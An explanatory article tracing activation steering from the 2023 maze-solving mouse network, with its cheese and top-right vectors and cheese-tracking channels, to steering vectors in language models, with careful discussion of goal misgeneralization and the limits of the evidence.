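# Activation steering's path from maze-solving policies to language models

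## The two kinds of network and the idea of adding a vector

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers mostly use it on language models, the networks that produce text. One line of work that led to this use began in early 2023 with a much smaller network, which moves a cartoon mouse through mazes in search of cheese.

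A neural network's calculation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are intermediate results that vary with the input. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. Activation steering changes some of the activations partway through a forward pass, and the remaining layers compute the output from the changed values.

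### The maze agent

The maze network comes from research on how trained agents fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted examples of an agent that keeps its skills in unfamiliar surroundings but uses them toward the wrong goal. They worked with Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In its Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top-right corner during training, an experiment that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had suggested earlier.

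They trained the mouse by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reaching the cheese brought a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the networks' internals, lists fifteen networks trained this way. For network n, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right n×n squares of each training maze. The study mainly examines the network with n = 5.

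The maze network takes a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze as input. The game grid has 25×25 squares, and walls fill the space around any smaller maze. The network outputs a probability for each of five actions (moving in one of the four directions or staying put). A network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions is called a policy network. This one has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, because Langosco and colleagues gave it a single frame at a time and left out the recurrent parts of the design they had borrowed, which would have carried information from one step to the next. Each move therefore depends only on the current picture.

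The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In testing, it could be anywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these runs. In others it passed the cheese and headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

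Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, and both the path and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. It was correct 82.4 per cent of the time, against 71.4 per cent for guessing "cheese" in every maze. Some of the remaining errors are presumably chance, since the mouse samples its moves from a probability distribution. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for path length, which one would not expect of an agent that compared routes by length alone.

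### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, a term they took from Rohin Shah and his co-authors, whose own *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats one of the game experiments. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something else. The intended objective is the reward the designers trained the agent on, here reaching the cheese. The behavioural objective is the reward that would fit what the agent actually does, here reaching the top-right corner. The mouse still navigates mazes well when it walks past the cheese to an empty corner. If it got stuck against walls in unfamiliar mazes, that would be a failure of capability instead.

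Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two probabilities for a path τ that the agent has walked. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents with all the goals one might ascribe to them, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over mechanical rules that serve no goal. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They computed both quantities for a toy 20×20 grid and concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in richer environments. The diagnosis for the maze mouse therefore rests on watching where it goes, and they allow that other objectives might fit the same behaviour. "Goal" in this sense describes behaviour and leaves open what inside the network produces it, which is the question that Mini and colleagues took up.

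The network with n = 5 is a fairly mild case. When the cheese was always in the corner square during training, the trained mouse ignored cheese placed elsewhere. As Langosco and colleagues widened the training region, the mouse found the cheese more often, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A network trained with a region of intermediate size has at least two destinations that an experimenter can push it towards or away from.

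### What a convolutional channel is

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. These sums form a grid with the same layout as the image, called a channel. If a filter gives a high number for a yellow patch, its channel has a high number where the cheese is, and that high number shifts with the cheese if it moves. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, and pooling steps in between shrink the grids by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

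The steering experiments on the mouse all take place at one layer about halfway through the network. Pooling has by then reduced each of the 128 channels to a 16×16 grid, for a total of 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. Each cell's position in the grid still corresponds to a region of the picture, so the layer coarsely preserves the layout of the maze. A cell does not match any single square of the maze, because 16 cells cover 25 squares along each side.

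Filters are small, so information spreads slowly across the grid. At this layer, a pixel in the corner of the image can influence only 25 of the 256 cells in any one channel, and a pixel in the middle can influence about 100. A cell at the far end of the maze from the cheese therefore cannot yet depend on the cheese. Only later layers combine information from the whole image to choose a move.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

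The language models used in steering are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate a passage, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

Inside, each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. It starts out as a code for the token and its place in the row, and every layer then adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line, which in simpler notation is

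h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and m_ℓ is the contribution of its feed-forward part, or MLP. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final list at each position into probabilities for the next token.

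Because a transformer's layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a steering vector enters the same way as a layer's own output. Attention reads the streams of earlier positions, so a change at the start of a text can affect everything after it. The maze network also contains blocks that add their output to their input, and the layer with the 32,768 activations comes directly after one of these additions. But its activations correspond to positions in an image instead of tokens in a text.

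### The operation

Write h for the activations at some point in a network, v for a list of numbers of the same length, and c for a single number. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + c·v

and the forward pass continues from h′. The list v is the steering vector and c is its coefficient. If h is (0.5, 2), v is (1, 1) and c is −1, then h′ is (−0.5, 1). A positive coefficient adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it.

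In the maze work and its successors, the experimenter computes v by running the network on a contrast pair, two inputs that differ mainly in one property, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For the mouse, the pair is a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracting the resulting "cheese vector" from the network's activations made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarizes current practice for language models as picking a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding the vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. The experimenter still has to choose the layer, the positions and the coefficient, and much of the difference between steering methods lies in those choices.

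The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Why Steering Works* (2026) also relies on. According to this hypothesis, concepts correspond approximately to directions in the space of activations, so moving along a direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and Mini and colleagues write that their results surprised them because training had never prepared the network for such additions. The hypothesis may also be incomplete for language models. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) cites benchmarks on which steering vectors are not fully reliable, and suggests this is a sign that a single added vector may miss part of what an instruction does.

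Prompting changes the network's input, whereas steering changes its activations while it processes that input. For the mouse, moving the cheese would be like changing the prompt. The effects of prompting and steering can still spread in similar ways. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares text at the front of a prompt with a vector added at the first token, and both influence later tokens because those tokens attend to earlier ones.

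Finetuning trains a network further on new examples and permanently changes its weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns when the experimenter stops adding the vector. Steering also usually needs less data, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The distinction has become less sharp since 2023 because some newer methods, reviewed in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), train the intervention itself with the same kind of objective as finetuning. The maze and GPT-2-XL vectors involved no training beyond what had produced the networks.

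The most similar method to adding a vector is editing the weights directly. A typical layer computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. If someone adds an edit E to the matrix, the layer computes Wh + Eh + b, so the effect of the edit depends on h. A steering vector adds the same c·v for any h. However, *Why Steering Works* points out that adding c·v after the layer gives the same result as replacing b with b + c·v, and Mini and colleagues describe their intervention as a "custom bias term". Adding a fixed vector at every position and for every input would therefore amount to a small weight edit. The 2023 additions were not equivalent to a fixed edit, because the maze researchers computed a new cheese vector for each maze, and the GPT-2-XL experiments added vectors only at the beginning of the text.

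### The order of events in 2023

The maze results first appeared as posts on the AI Alignment Forum in early 2023. Alexander Turner proposed and supervised the project, and Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer worked on it with support from SERI MATS, a mentorship programme. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects four of the posts in a sequence dated April 20; TurnTrout is Turner's name on the forum. The post on GPT-2-XL followed in May 2023, according to vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*.

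In August 2023 Turner, Lisa Thiergart and colleagues turned that post into a preprint, first titled *Activation Addition* and now *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They have since revised it. The abstract now mentions LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024, so some of the content is newer than the original preprint.

The work on mazes came before the work on language models, although its paper came later. Mini and colleagues submitted the maze paper on October 12, 2023, about two months after the preprint on language models, which they cite. Rimsky and colleagues followed in December 2023 with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, in which they computed each vector from hundreds of contrast pairs instead of one.

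## How the cheese and top-right vectors were made and what they did

Each cheese vector comes from a single contrast pair. Subtracting a cheese vector was the first edit the maze researchers tried on the network. Turner later recalled, in a comment under the first post by Mini and colleagues, that in January 2023 he had seen it work in only a few mazes. The post, published that March, reported a test on 100 mazes.

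### The recipe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the same maze twice, once with the cheese and once without it. In both pictures the mouse stands on its starting square.
2. Run the network once on each picture and record the activations.
3. At one layer, subtract the activations for the picture without cheese from those for the picture with cheese. The result is the cheese vector for that maze.
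4. Put the mouse in the maze with the cheese in view, and subtract the same vector at the same layer in every forward pass.

The vector has 32,768 entries, one for each activation in the layer. The researchers had no theoretical reason for choosing this layer. Turner writes that they subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and kept the only layer where the result seemed interesting. The method therefore seems to depend a good deal on the choice of layer.

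Mini and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations at the chosen layer. Suppose the picture with cheese gives (1, 3) and the picture without it gives (0, 2). The cheese vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Later the mouse stands in the top-right corner with the cheese still in view, and the layer's unmodified activations would be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which the remaining layers turn into probabilities for the next move.

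In their paper, Mini and colleagues write the activations at this layer as a function of the walls, the cheese's position and the mouse's position. For a fixed maze, let A(cheese, s) be the activations when the mouse is on square s and the cheese is present, and A(none, s) the activations for the same picture without the cheese. If s₀ is the starting square, the cheese vector is

v = A(cheese, s₀) − A(none, s₀)

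On every square s the researchers then add c·v to A(cheese, s), with c = −1 for plain subtraction.

### Why the result is not trivial

When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting v from A(cheese, s₀) leaves exactly A(none, s₀), so the network must behave as if the maze held no cheese. In the small example, (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). The researchers keep subtracting the same v after the mouse leaves that square, but the result is then no longer guaranteed.

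To see what happens elsewhere, write D(s) = A(cheese, s) − A(none, s) for the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is on s. Then v is D(s₀), and

A(cheese, s) − v = A(none, s) + [D(s) − D(s₀)]

The bracket is an error term. It vanishes only if the cheese makes the same difference to the activations from both squares.

If the researchers had subtracted at the input, the mouse's position would not have affected the result, because the cheese fills the same pixels wherever the mouse is. A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues noted that subtracting pixels would simply remove the cheese from the picture. Halfway through the network, the mouse's position can affect the result. The earlier layers include nonlinear steps, so the cheese's effect on an activation can depend on whatever else influences that activation, including the mouse.

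The network's small filters limit how often this happens. At this layer a pixel influences cells up to about five places away in each direction, so no cell can depend on both the mouse and the cheese once they are more than about ten cells apart. If the cheese is that far from both s₀ and s, the bracket is zero and the subtraction again reproduces the cheese-free activations exactly. On a grid 16 cells wide, only large mazes have that much room. When the cheese is closer to either one, the later layers may receive activations that no real picture would produce.

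### How the researchers judged the mouse's behaviour

A single run doesn't reliably show the effect of an edit, because the mouse picks each move at random according to the network's probabilities. Ulisse Mini proposed maps of arrows instead. A program places the mouse on every free square in turn, runs the network, and draws an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is up minus down. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put, the arrow extends 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. Mini and colleagues drew one map for the unmodified network, one for the edited network, and one for the difference between them.

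The arrows lose some information. Where a square has no arrow, the mouse may stay put, or it may be equally likely to go left or right. Each map covers a whole maze, but somebody has to interpret it by eye. Most of the findings about the two vectors rest on this kind of inspection, often of only a few mazes per claim.

The main numerical tests measure the probability that the network assigns, at the decision square, to stepping towards the cheese or towards the top-right corner. A large change in this probability makes a different destination likely, but the tests don't measure how many runs end at the cheese.

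### Subtracting the cheese vector

The game generates each maze from a number called a seed, and Mini and colleagues used seeds 0 to 99 for the main test. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while that of other actions, such as turning back or standing still, hardly changed. The probability of a step towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, where it increased by 0.005.

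At the fork the mouse mostly took the other sensible route, so it had not become generally confused. This matters because any large enough disturbance might have made it less likely to go to the cheese. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. In the maze they show, the arrows became small and scattered, and the mouse's policy was no longer coherent. They give no figures for this control, and it rules out only the simplest alternative explanation, that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect as the cheese vector.

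Mini and colleagues also tried reusing a cheese vector in other mazes. The vector from seed 0 had no visible effect in seed 3. It did work in seed 795, which has different walls from seed 0 but has its cheese at the same place in the picture. Transfer also often succeeded when the cheese was up to about two squares from its original position, horizontally and vertically. They describe this range as a qualitative result, so it comes from inspecting maps.

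Because the filters have a short reach, the vector is exactly zero over much of the grid, and subtracting it doesn't change the activations around a distant piece of cheese. Some limit on distance is therefore expected, though its size is less obvious. Two squares is short compared with the filters' reach, which suggests that the later layers depend on the finer pattern of activations around the cheese.

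### Adding the cheese vector

Mini and colleagues first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, which they could turn up or down. If so, adding it should have drawn the mouse to the cheese more strongly, but adding it with a coefficient of +1 had almost no effect in the same kind of decision-square test. A ceiling effect can't fully explain this, because the median starting value was 0.81, so half of the mazes started at or below 0.81 and had room to rise. Peli Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture, in which case adding it would contribute little beyond what the network had already detected.

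Mini and colleagues report that trying to optimize the coefficient for the cheese vector, and later for the top-right vector, made no appreciable difference, so the asymmetry remained. Plain addition and subtraction worked best.

### The search for another vector

The cheese vector could have been a lucky find. In January 2023, Turner looked for vectors for things other than the cheese but failed to find any. Lisa Thiergart, another researcher who worked with the team, also searched for a vector that would send the mouse to the top-right corner. Later, when Turner expressed optimism that similar arithmetic would work in language models, a colleague objected that the maze network should then have more than one such vector.

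Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he could not find another within a day. He thought for five minutes and gave his first new idea a 30 per cent chance of working. It worked, and he published the result on March 31. He does not list the candidates that failed in January, so readers cannot tell what share of plausible contrast pairs give a usable vector. The success was also partly due to what the team had learned about the network in the meantime.

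Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more inclined to head toward the extreme top-right corner when the maze's open squares let it get closer to that corner. Turner isolated this property with a contrast pair: the original maze and the same maze with an added path to the extreme top-right square. The mouse is on its starting square in both, and the cheese stays where it is. The top-right vector is the activations for the maze with the path minus the activations for the original, at the same layer as before. In Turner's experience, opening up an isolated square in the corner did not work, so the connection seems to matter as well as the open space.

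The paper's formula for this vector differs from Turner's recipe, probably by mistake. In the main text, Mini and colleagues subtract the activations for the altered maze from those for the original, and leave the cheese out of the altered maze. A caption in their appendix gives the opposite order, which agrees with Turner's. The order matters to anyone repeating the experiment because it determines the vector's sign, and the two signs had very different effects.

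### Adding the top-right vector

In seed 0, the unmodified mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. It heads up and to the right but settles in a dead end well below the corner. When Turner added the top-right vector with a coefficient of 1, the arrows on his map led to the corner. Most of the change was in the upper right quarter of the maze. He shows similar maps for seeds 2 and 22. In seed 1, a small maze, the vector had no effect. He found that smaller mazes usually responded less, but did not know why.

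Mini and colleagues also measured the top-right vector's effect in 100 mazes. They compared the probability of stepping towards the corner at the decision square with and without the vector added, and they report a strong increase. This supports the claim that the vector makes the mouse prefer the corner to the cheese at the fork. The test does not cover what happens beyond the fork, so the maps are the evidence for the effect in seed 0, where the mouse passes its old dead end and reaches the extreme corner.

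Turner also varied the coefficient in seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect on the arrows in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up to the corner instead of down |
| 10 | Much as before, with up more likely in the right-most column |
| 20 | Down and left become much more likely on every square |

He concludes that one can add a little attraction or a lot by choosing the coefficient. In this one maze, the maps support that only for the step from 0.5 to 1. From 1 to 10 the behaviour changes little, and by 20 it has broken down, with the vector pushing the mouse away from the corner instead of attracting it there. This is consistent with the paper's finding that tuning the coefficient brought no appreciable gain.

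Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing. Turner shows this for seeds 0 and 2, and Mini and colleagues confirm it in their decision-square test, where subtraction did not lower the probability of going towards the corner. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why the cheese vector has much effect only when subtracted and the top-right vector only when added.

### Transfer of the top-right vector

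Top-right vectors transferred to other mazes better than cheese vectors did. When Turner added the vector from seed 0 in seed 2, the mouse went to the top-right corner. In seed 28, the same vector made the mouse go up and then right, though not quite as far as the corner. A vector from the small maze of seed 1 had a stranger effect in the much larger maze of seed 60, making the mouse navigate competently to the middle.

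Turner shows three pictures and gives no success rate, but the pictures suggest that the top-right vector is limited by its dependence on position, as the cheese vector is. The walls in the contrast pair differ only near the added path, so the top-right vector is also zero in distant cells. In large mazes the top-right corner is always in roughly the same part of the picture, whereas the cheese can be anywhere, so a top-right vector from one large maze will usually work in another. A small maze sits in the middle of the picture with walls all around it, so its top-right corner is near the centre, and its vector would act there in a larger maze.

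### Combining the two vectors

An experimenter can subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector in the same forward pass. In the maze that Turner shows, the mouse then ignored the cheese and reached the corner. He describes the effects as roughly additive and was surprised that the vectors combined so well. Mini and colleagues are a little more cautious in the paper, writing in the experiment's heading that the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere". Both accounts use maps as evidence, and neither measures how close the combined change comes to the sum of the separate changes.

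Combining the two vectors was a fairly easy test of composition. Ignoring the cheese and going to the corner are compatible, and at the decision square both edits favour the same step. Each vector is also zero except near what differs in its contrast pair, so if the cheese is far from the corner, the vectors mostly occupy different cells and cannot interfere at the layer where they are applied. Later layers could still have combined the changes incoherently, but in this example they did not. A harder test would use vectors that overlap on the grid or push the mouse towards different places.

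Several things about the experiments puzzled Turner. He had expected activations outside the usual range to break the network's calculations. He also didn't see why the vector should be independent of the walls, since the network might well have mixed information about the corner with information about a particular maze's layout. The small reach of the filters partly explains this independence, because a cell near the corner receives no information about walls on the far side of the maze. It doesn't explain why the later layers still work when the vector is ten times its normal size.

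### Agents trained with other cheese regions

All of these results come from the network with n = 5. Turner avoided looking at results from the 14 networks with other cheese regions so that he could test his predictions. Before checking, he wrote down an 80 per cent probability that the cheese vector would visibly work on at least 7 of them. By "work" he meant roughly that, in a maze where the mouse normally goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would substantially reduce the number of arrows pointing towards the cheese.

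He reports success for every network from 3×3 to 15×15, which makes 12 of the 14. The remaining two hardly test the method:

- The 1×1 network ignores cheese outside the corner anyway. Subtracting the vector changes nothing because there is no cheese-seeking to remove, so Turner calls this success vacuous.
- The 2×2 network only rarely moves towards the cheese. It does not do so in seed 0, the maze Turner used for most of his examples, and he shows seed 16 instead, where the edit turns the mouse away at one square beside the cheese. He calls this case somewhat ambiguous.

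Mini and colleagues likewise left the 1×1 and 2×2 networks out of their statistics on other agents, because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

The prediction held by a wide margin, and because it was recorded beforehand, the result is harder to dismiss as cherry-picking. But Turner applied his criterion by looking at maps, and he published no arrow counts or decision-square probabilities for these networks. For the 7×7 network, the arrows in seed 0 turn clearly away from the cheese. The effect is less clear for the 14×14 network, where the unmodified mouse runs to the cheese from the other side of the maze and the edited one weakly avoids it. Turner thought a smaller coefficient might suit this network better.

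The check also covers only the cheese vector, in networks with the same design, game and training method. Attempts in other environments had made little progress by the end of 2023. In October 2023, the student Eddie Wei described a "key vector" for MiniGrid in *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and may need a key to open a door. Wei had trained agents there, but he listed replicating the maze results as future work.

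Adding the cheese vector failed to make the mouse more attracted to the cheese in the 5×5 network, but it succeeded in the 6×6 network, one of the 12, when Turner tried it in the seed 0 maze. Subtracting the vector had much the same effect in both networks. This is a single maze, but it means that the recipe alone can't explain why only subtraction worked in the 5×5 network, because the recipe was identical and only the trained weights differed.

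## Whether the cheese vector carries a goal or the sight of the cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector turned the mouse away from the cheese before anyone knew what the vector contained. By construction, the vector holds every difference the cheese makes to one layer's activations. Those differences could reflect how much the mouse seeks cheese in general, where the cheese is, or how the network turns the cheese's position into a move.

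### Three readings of the vector

A toy model keeps these possibilities apart. Suppose the pull on the mouse towards a square x is

pull(x) = g · k(x) · z(x)

Here z(x) is a signal that cheese is at x, high at the cheese and near zero elsewhere. The factor k(x) is how strongly the later layers turn a signal at x into moves towards x. The factor g is a general desire for cheese, a single number that applies wherever the cheese is. Nobody has found these three quantities separately in the network, and the formula only defines the readings.

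The cheese vector is an increase in g on the desire reading, the signal z at the cheese's position on the sight reading, and an increase in k on the link reading. A vector can't alter the weights of the later layers, but it could change k, for example by pushing an activation low enough that a later step sets it to zero.

| Reading | Subtracting the vector | Adding the vector | Subtracting it in another maze |
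|---|---|---|---|
| Desire (g) | Less pull towards cheese anywhere | More pull towards cheese | Works wherever the cheese is |
| Sight (z) | Mouse behaves as if the cheese were gone | Little change if the signal is already at full strength, otherwise more pull | Works only with cheese in about the same place |
| Link (k) | Signal remains, but the mouse doesn't act on it | More pull towards cheese | Works everywhere if the link is general, nearby if it is local |

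All three readings predict that subtraction makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, so the main result doesn't distinguish between them. Addition failed in the 5×5 network, which counts against both the desire and link readings. The vector also failed to transfer to mazes with cheese more than about two squares away. This counts against a general desire and a general link, though a local link could still explain it.

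The network's design already made it unlikely that the vector carries a goal at this layer. The cheese has not yet affected distant cells there, so the vector cannot contain a setting that applies across the whole maze. The vector from seed 0 also failed to work in seed 3, which is evidence against a later layer adding up the cheese signals from all positions to produce a general drive toward cheese. If a later layer did this, subtracting a vector from another part of the grid would lower the total just as well.

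### Local blindness

Peli Grietzer hypothesized that subtracting the cheese vector blinds the mouse to cheese at one place in the picture, a version of the view that the vector carries the sight of the cheese. If so, a cheese vector from one maze should also work in a different maze with the cheese in the same place, and it did.

The hypothesis explains the failure of addition only if the signal is already at full strength. This may be true of the 5×5 network, but adding the vector did increase the 6×6 network's attraction to cheese in the one maze Turner tried. Either the signal in that network was below full strength, or its vector contains something besides the cheese's location.

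A more direct test compares subtracting the cheese vector with removing the cheese from the maze. If the vector contains only the sight of the cheese, both should give the same arrows on every square. Mini and colleagues found that the arrows matched in seeds 0 and 12 but differed in seed 7 and a few other mazes. They concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

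The exceptions could have causes other than motivation. Seed 7 is a 5×5 maze, only about three cells wide on the layer's grid, so the mouse is always close to the cheese. A vector from the starting square may therefore remove too much or too little of the cheese's effect on other squares. The comparison also relies on maps and includes no count of how many mazes differed.

The commenter who had considered subtracting pixels also suggested testing subtraction at different layers to find where the network stops decoding the picture and starts to plan. Subtraction should work until that layer and fail from there on. The vector seems to work at only one layer, though Turner had not rechecked this recently. Failure at later layers would fit the commenter's idea, but failure at earlier layers would be odd, because the filters' reach is even shorter there and subtraction should reproduce the cheese-free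 activations more exactly. Part of the explanation may be that some layers lie inside blocks with a bypass, which would carry the cheese's effects around the edit.

### From the vector to eleven channels

Grietzer also went through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed channel 55, which has positive values at the cheese, usually around 0.6, and slightly negative ones elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became a little less inclined to seek cheese, and he saw no other effect.

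Ulisse Mini had built a maze editor, and Turner had built a display of the activations that updated whenever someone changed the maze. With these tools, Grietzer and Turner moved the cheese and looked at all 128 channels. In eleven cheese-tracking channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), a patch of activation visibly moved with the cheese.

A channel that tracks the cheese's position may not affect the mouse's moves, and it may also contain other information, such as the position of walls. To test both possibilities, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces some activations with those from a different input. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the values of the eleven channels with those from a second maze, left the other 117 channels unchanged, and let the forward pass continue.

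If the eleven channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a second maze should change the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere in that maze, but not when only the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

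The gap shows that the cheese location in these channels affects what the mouse does, and the 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry something else. A figure well below 100 per cent for cheese elsewhere is unsurprising, because in some mazes the mouse takes the same step whether or not it goes for the cheese, and the unreplaced channels may still contain traces of the original location.

Another version of the test gave weaker support. For the first 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random:

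| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters only when the cheese-tracking channels are replaced. But replacing their activations with ones from a maze with cheese in the same place still had about 70 per cent of the effect of using a random maze, and more effect than replacing the other channels. Turner would have expected location to make a bigger difference if the channels carried only location. One possible reason is that the researchers had picked unusually influential channels. The measure also averages over many squares where the policy doesn't have to choose between destinations, which can hide a large change at the fork.

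### Moving the target by hand

Resampling copies a whole activation pattern from another maze. Mini and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a position they chose and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese. They had tuned the +5.5 value by hand on seed 0, and it is about nine times the channel's usual activation at the cheese.

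Here the high value attracts the mouse to a place where there is no cheese, so its position on the grid must matter. Channel 55 therefore probably does more than turn a general desire for cheese up or down. In another test, the researchers overwrote the whole channel with −0.2 everywhere except for a high value at the target. The mouse responded in much the same way, which suggests that the finer pattern of negative values matters little.

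To measure how well such edits work, the researchers took the cheese out of the maze and calculated a normalized path probability for every square. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path from the start. For a path of t moves with probabilities p₁ to pₜ,

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

If a path has two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, P is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring lower just because their paths are longer.

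On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 over all open squares when the researchers edited channel 55 to target each square in turn. It averaged 0.695 when they instead set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. If every move on a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.695, that chance would double to about 2.6 per cent. Neither P nor these percentages measure how often the mouse reaches the target, because they exclude detours.

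Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because a single high number per channel only crudely approximates the activations that real cheese produces.

Neither edit could steer the mouse to every part of the maze. The farther a square was from the path to the top-right corner, the less likely the mouse was to go there, although editing still raised the probability at every distance. Resampling had the same limit. With channels from a maze whose cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right. In the toy model, this means that k(x) varies with x, so the same signal, like real cheese, has more effect in some places than in others.

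### The case for calling it a goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". The representations are redundant and distributed because several channels track the cheese, and retargetable because editing those channels changes where the mouse goes. They say they know of no earlier work that pinpointed goal representations inside a trained policy network.

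They start from the mouse's behaviour. The regression on three distances was 82.4 per cent accurate, against a baseline of 71.4 per cent, and they take this as evidence that the mouse pursues different goals depending on the maze, rather than choosing between them at random. They then trace one of these goals to circuits that use the eleven channels.

All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger. The distance between the cheese and the corner contributed most to accuracy, which fell to 75.9 per cent without it but stayed near 82 when either of the other two was dropped. The cheese therefore attracts the mouse most strongly in places like those where it was located during training.

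The researchers also infer that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit, because the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese has a separate effect. But that distance and the path length correlate at 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Among the thirteen networks trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two distances had negative coefficients in all thirteen.

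The regression supports the claim that the mouse's choice depends on the maze. It is weaker evidence that the mouse has a goal, because a set of simple rules for turning at forks could be just as predictable. The retargeting results add evidence for a goal, since the mouse finds its way around the maze's unedited walls to the new place. The network can apparently use its ordinary navigation to reach a target the experimenter supplies.

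### Belief or motivation

A commenter on the first post by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The commenter thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, because moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

Grietzer answered that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start computations that each favour going to the cheese under slightly different conditions, rather than being interchangeable records of one location. On this view, each channel responds to what the network sees by triggering its own kind of pursuit. Some evidence supports this, since clamping channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping channel 55, but clamping channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. According to the post, the researchers did not yet deeply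 understand how the later layers use any of these channels.

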